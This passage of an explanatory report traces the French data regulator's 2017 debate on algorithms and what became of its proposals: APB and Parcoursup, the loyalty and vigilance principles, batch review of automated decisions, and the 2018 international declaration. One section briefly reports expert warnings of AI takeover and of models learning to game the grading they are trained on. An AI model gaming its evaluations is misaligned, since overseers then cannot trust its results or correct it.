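- Rejected candidates who asked for reasons received a list of the legal criteria, with no mention of an algorithm.
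- The ministry's contract with the Toulouse institute had no clause on data security.

The ministry had three months to comply.

The education news site Café pédagogique objected that keeping placements out of human hands was the whole point of APB. The objection had some force. When APB launched, Roger-François Gauthier, a specialist in education policy, had said it ended a "mafia-like" system in which headteachers and inspectors decided places behind closed doors, with piles of recommendation letters. But the CNIL wanted someone to review a placement when a candidate objected, not to place 850,000 people by hand. The harder problem was that the rules gave the reviewer no reason to prefer one tied applicant to another.

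The government solved this by changing the rules. The minister said that France had to "turn the page" on the draw, and Parcoursup replaced APB in January 2018. Under Parcoursup, universities rank the applicants for oversubscribed degrees, taking account of their school records. The Constitutional Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) points out that APB could not do this. Algorithms remained part of admissions, because universities can use their own to help with the ranking. In its 2020 decision, the Council required universities to publish their criteria after each round of admissions and to say how far they had used algorithms.

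Demiaux and Si Abdallah thought the debate about APB had wrongly focused on the algorithm. The draw was a political choice, and the alternatives were to select students or to pay for more places. Volunteers in Montpellier made the same point when they called the algorithm a "scapegoat" between politicians and the people who complained about their decisions. The programmers had noted in the code which official instruction led to each change, so it was possible to trace who had decided what. In a doctoral thesis on APB, Raccurt (2023) likewise connects the system's sudden politicisation to a wider debate about how the State manages access to higher education.

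### What the report set aside

Demiaux and Si Abdallah excluded what they called strong AI, meaning systems that might become fully autonomous and even turn against people. They wrote that "the most competent voices" regarded such predictions as fantasies at best and sometimes as lies, which drew attention away from discrimination and data protection. They traced the fear to Hollywood, to Silicon Valley and to celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They contrasted this with the scepticism of leading computer scientists, but named only Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. Falque-Pierrotin's preface took a similar tone and called AI "the great myth of our time".

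This was a reasonable limit on the debate's scope, because the partners had shown little interest in hypothetical technology and a data protection authority had more to offer on systems already in use. But it was a one-sided account of expert opinion, even in 2017. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had been warning about loss of control since 2014.

By 2026, some of the strongest warnings about AI were coming from people who had helped build it. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said nobody knew how to keep superintelligence under control.

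These forecasts may be wrong, but their reasoning is closer to the CNIL's debate than the report acknowledged. Christiano worries that training rewards AI models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they learn to game the grading. At the launch in January 2017, the data scientist Paul Duan had described a milder version of the problem. YouTube's recommendation algorithm promoted whichever video would keep a visitor watching longest, and Duan attributed its possible harmful effects to that choice of measure.

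## What rules for algorithms did the CNIL propose, and what became of them?

In 2017 the 1978 Act and the laws against discrimination already applied to algorithms, but Demiaux and Si Abdallah saw gaps in the Act. It applies only to personal data, and a program could plan the menus of every school canteen in France, changing what millions of children eat, without using any personal data. It protects individuals, so it offers little help when finely targeted political advertising harms an election as a whole. The rights it gives people are also hard to use, because a person has to learn that an algorithm was involved, find out who runs it and ask for an explanation.

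The CNIL's report proposed two general principles, loyalty and vigilance, along with a new approach to human intervention in automated decisions and six practical recommendations. The principles went furthest, because the CNIL helped write them into an international declaration in 2018. France has since created several things that resemble the recommendations, but there is rarely evidence that the CNIL prompted them.

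### Loyalty

The idea came from the Conseil d'État's *Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux*, its annual study for 2014, where it applied only to online platforms that list or rank what other people offer. A loyal platform ranks in good faith and does not distort the results for purposes unrelated to its users' interests. It has to choose criteria that serve users and tell them what those criteria are, whether or not they ask.

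If a booking site ranked hotels by the commission they pay, a transparency rule alone would only require it to disclose this. The loyalty principle would also require it to justify using commission as a criterion for someone who wants a good room.

CNNum (2015), the council that advises the French government on digital policy, noted that article 19 of the Digital Republic bill partly enacted the principle. The final Act adopted the easier part, requiring platforms to tell consumers clearly how they rank results. It does not limit the criteria platforms may choose.

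Demiaux and Si Abdallah wanted to extend loyalty to all algorithms, including those that use no personal data. They asked whether a program that advises doctors should be allowed to give much weight to keeping hospital beds full. They also wanted "the interest of users" to include the collective interests of society, such as people's exposure to a range of opinions, and of groups that exist only because an algorithm sorted people into them, such as customers with a certain mix of habits and postcodes.

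The extension makes the principle harder to apply, because what users want and what society needs can differ. If a man wants only videos that confirm his politics, a loyal recommendation program could give him those or show him something else. The CNIL did not settle which. Its English summary of December 2017 stated that the users' interest "must prevail in any case". By May 2018, when the CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018) announced the English edition of the report, the CNIL had dropped that sentence and asked only that an algorithm's criteria not be "completely at odds with certain key collective interests". A company could meet that test quite easily, and neither text specified who would decide which interests were key.

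Demiaux and Si Abdallah raised a more basic objection themselves. People who call an algorithm loyal usually mean that its designers are acting in good faith. But a learning algorithm can discriminate because of patterns in its data that the designers never noticed and may not understand, so their good faith guarantees very little. Demiaux and Si Abdallah therefore proposed judging the results, and said that a loyal algorithm should not create or reinforce discrimination, even without its designers' knowledge. This standard is much more demanding, and nobody can promise in advance to meet it.

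### Vigilance

The principle of vigilance was meant to deal with this problem. Designers who cannot guarantee how a program will behave can still commit to checking what it does and correcting it. For example, a recruitment program might shortlist fewer and fewer women over fifty, even though nobody instructed it to exclude them. No rejected applicant could see the pattern from her own case, but an employer that compared the shortlists with the applications every month would probably notice it.

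Demiaux and Si Abdallah gave two further reasons for the principle. The first was that people tend to trust computers too much, a risk the Tricot commission had already identified in the 1970s. The second was that responsibility gets lost along what they called the "algorithmic chain". One company collects the data, another trains the program, a third buys it, and one of the buyer's employees uses it on a member of the public. Each may assume that somebody else has checked for harm. They therefore wanted everyone in the chain, including the final user, to be vigilant.

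When everyone shares a duty, each person can easily leave it to the others. Demiaux and Si Abdallah partly addressed this by proposing that any organisation deploying an algorithm should have to state who is responsible for what. They did not say how often anyone should check the algorithm, or how bad its results would have to be before someone switched it off. Without such details, a regulator would struggle to show that a company had not been vigilant enough.

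### Checking decisions in batches

The report's most controversial idea concerned the ban on solely automated decisions. Demiaux and Si Abdallah thought that exceptions had left little of the ban, and that society had become more tolerant of automation. In 1981 the CNIL had rejected GAMIN, a health ministry system that used about 70 pieces of information to pick out children at psychological or social risk, even though the ministry had promised that humans would be involved. Demiaux and Si Abdallah doubted that the CNIL would decide the same way in 2017.

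They also noted that organisations automate decisions to save time, and that a serious human review of each one would use up most of the time saved. They suggested that humans might instead examine a system's settings and effects, and periodically review decisions in batches. The rule could vary with the stakes, so that in medicine, for example, a person might still have to consider every case.

If a housing agency's program decides 10,000 applications a year and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one employee. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take about 33 hours. But if the program gets 200 decisions wrong, the sample will contain, on average, only eight of those errors and won't help the other 192 applicants.

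But the sample can reveal a pattern that employees who each review a few files a day might not notice, even if they correct the errors in their own cases. Suppose half of the 200 errors fall on 500 applicants from one district. The sample would contain about 20 people from that district, with four errors, and about 380 people from elsewhere, also with four errors. The difference between an error rate of 20 percent in the district and 1 percent elsewhere would be easy to see.

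The obvious solution is to check samples for patterns and also let anyone who is refused ask for a review. If 300 applicants asked for one, the reviews would take another 25 hours. This would still leave out people who did not know they could object or did not suspect a mistake.

European regulators took a stricter view in the same months. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a decision counts as solely automated unless someone with the power to change it has considered that particular case. In the housing example, 9,600 decisions would remain solely automated however carefully the agency studied its sample, and the agency would need one of the GDPR's exceptions to make them lawfully. The Conseil d'État had taken a similar line in 2014. It wanted human intervention to be "real and not only formal", according to *Question écrite n° 67500*, a question to the government from the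 deputy Le Ray.

Falque-Pierrotin chaired both bodies at the time. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, since the guidelines interpreted existing law and the CNIL's report considered whether to change it. So far, lawmakers have mostly kept to the individual approach. The EU's AI Act of 2024 generally requires two people to confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires that a human be able to understand the output, avoid over-relying on it, and override it, which leaves some room for checking samples.

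### The six recommendations

The recommendations were addressed to companies and the public as well as the State:

1. Teach ethics to everyone in the algorithmic chain. Some professions might need a "licence" to use AI.
2. Make systems understandable, and give people a named team they can contact.
3. Design systems that leave users in control. School leavers, for example, could have tried out different lists of choices in APB before submitting one.
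4. Set up a national platform for auditing algorithms.
5. Fund research on ethical AI, including a public-interest project to which citizens would donate data they had retrieved from companies.
6. Strengthen ethics within companies, for instance through ethics committees.

Few of these ideas were the CNIL's alone. Demiaux and Si Abdallah had drawn on the debate and on earlier reports by the Conseil d'État, CNNum, the White House and several research bodies. It is therefore difficult to attribute later developments to their report in particular.

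The best-documented link is with Cédric Villani's advice on France's AI strategy. His March 2018 report, *For a Meaningful AI*, proposes a national ethics committee for digital technology and cites the CNIL's report on the same page. It also identifies the same gaps in the law as the CNIL, which it calls "blind spots", and attributes them to the law's focus on personal data. Villani may have taken this point from the CNIL, though many specialists were making it.

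Falque-Pierrotin had rejected the idea of a small expert committee, but in December 2019 France set one up on a trial basis, attached to the national bioethics committee, and made it permanent in 2024. The CNIL kept its own ethical role, and since 2021 it has held a yearly public event on digital ethics, smaller than the 2017 debate. The 2024 event was about AI and free will.

The audit platform was the most concrete proposal. Regulators that lacked technical staff were already asking the CNIL to examine algorithms for them. France's financial markets authority, which had the skills, had relied on an analysis of a trading algorithm called Soap in a 2015 decision against Euronext Paris and the trading firm Virtu. Demiaux and Si Abdallah wanted the State to list its expertise and share it between authorities. They accepted that reading millions of lines of code would often be pointless for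 machine-learning algorithms. Auditors could instead study a program's results or test it with invented profiles. To look for sex discrimination in a recruitment program, for example, they could submit pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex.

In August 2020 the government created PEReN, a team of data scientists that helps ministries and regulators analyse digital platforms. It shares scarce technical skills between authorities, much as the CNIL had proposed, but it concentrates on platforms and has no general duty to audit the algorithms that employers, banks or hospitals use. The idea also didn't come only from the CNIL, since Villani had recommended a body of public experts to audit algorithms. In January 2025 the government set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its safety, which links PEReN with the national testing laboratory, the state cybersecurity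 agency and Inria. This is closer to the network the CNIL had in mind, although INESIA focuses on advanced AI and its security. Neither resemblance proves that the government was following the CNIL's advice.

The CNIL also built up its own expertise by creating an AI department in January 2023, initially with five people. That May, it published an action plan to study how AI systems work, guide developers, support French and European companies, and audit systems. The 2017 report can explain only part of this work, because the launch of ChatGPT had made it more urgent.

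The 2017 report had left open whether lawmakers should revise the limits on collecting data to make room for AI. By 2025 the department had concluded that the existing law could accommodate it. Developers may train models on very large datasets if they select and clean the data to avoid unnecessary personal information. AI companies welcomed this kind of flexibility, but it also limits what the duty to avoid unnecessary data can achieve, because a developer can argue that it needs a great deal of data.

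The AI Act gives the CNIL a further role. Unlike the 1978 Act, it applies whether or not a system uses personal data, which closes one of the gaps that Demiaux and Si Abdallah identified. It requires countries to entrust supervision of some sensitive uses, including many by the police and border authorities, to data protection authorities or to bodies with similar independence. In September 2025 the French government published a plan to divide the work among more than a dozen authorities. The CNIL would oversee the ban on emotion recognition at work, among other things, and the consumer protection authority would coordinate. The plan needed legislation to give the authorities their powers.

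### The 2018 international declaration

Falque-Pierrotin could also promote the principles through the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, a group of about 119 authorities. According to RightsCon, it had elected her chair in September 2017. In March 2018 she told Joyeux that the CNIL was promoting loyalty and vigilance globally, and that the conference needed a draft recommendation on AI that year.

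The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners adopted the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The CNIL wrote it with the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Italian data protection authority, and fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it. Its six principles are fairness, vigilance and accountability, transparency, responsible design, individual rights, and the reduction of bias. Falque-Pierrotin's term as chair of the conference ended at the same meeting, and Elizabeth Denham, the British information commissioner, succeeded her.

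The declaration's wording clearly shows the CNIL's influence. It calls for "continued attention and vigilance", the exact phrase the CNIL had used in English the year before. It also refers to "the whole chain of actors" and to the "reachability" of systems, an unusual word that corresponds to *joignabilité*, the French report's term for having a team people can contact. "Fairness" is weaker evidence, since data protection law already used the term. But the declaration also calls for developers to consider effects on groups and on society at large, which the CNIL had added to the principle of loyalty.

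The text did not include the proposal to check decisions in batches. The commissioners supported each person's right to avoid a solely automated decision where the law grants that right, and to challenge the decision where it does not. They recommended audits and continuous monitoring to supplement these rights.

The declaration was not binding, but it set up a permanent working group to turn its principles into guidance. According to the Global Privacy Assembly (2019), as the conference is now called, the group held its first meeting by telephone in January 2019, with the CNIL as one of three co-chairs. By that autumn, 19 delegations and observers had taken part or expressed interest, a small share of the membership.

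### What Falque-Pierrotin has said since

Falque-Pierrotin's own statements were simpler than the CNIL's texts. She told Joyeux that loyalty meant algorithms "must not betray their users or the community". Vigilance meant reviewing them continually because they were complex and kept changing. She did not mention batch supervision, and it is unclear whether she favoured it. In May 2018, in a comment the CNIL published with the report's English edition, she said only that the report was "helping to lay the groundwork" for collective thinking about AI.

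She went further in an article of December 2018, which disputed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that free will is already dead and that people's choices merely reflect outside forces. If AI was weakening people's ability to choose, she wrote, lawmakers should consider new rights to restore it. Earlier generations had won civil and political rights, then social rights, then rights concerning the environment and future generations. The next step might be rights over the digital systems that surround everyone. She suggested that these could include loyalty and vigilance, and gave the protection of a varied public debate as an example. She did not explain how anyone would enforce such a right in court.

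None of the tributes that Carson collected when Falque-Pierrotin left the CNIL mentioned the debate on algorithms. She has said little in public about regulating AI since 2019. From 2020 until her term ended on 15 June 2026, she chaired the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), France's gambling regulator. In her exit interview with SBC News, she talked about tax, advertising and the spread of gambling among young people.

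She did, however, adopt an algorithm at the end of her term. ANJ's *Algorithme d’identification des joueurs excessifs* (2026), which she signed on 19 May, approved a formula for detecting problem gamblers from data that operators must archive. The formula sorts players into four groups, from recreational to "manifestly excessive". SBC News (2026) reported that researchers had supervised its validation against the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, an established measure. It identifies about 600,000 excessive players, around 300,000 of them manifestly so. In a statement quoted by SoloAzar, Falque-Pierrotin called it an "innovative, high-performance tool" but did not mention rules for AI.

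Operators can choose whether to use the formula, but in 2027 the ANJ will be able to compare the number of excessive gamblers each operator reports with the number the algorithm finds. This form of batch supervision has the same weakness as the sample of housing decisions, because an operator could report the right number of excessive gamblers and still have identified the wrong people.
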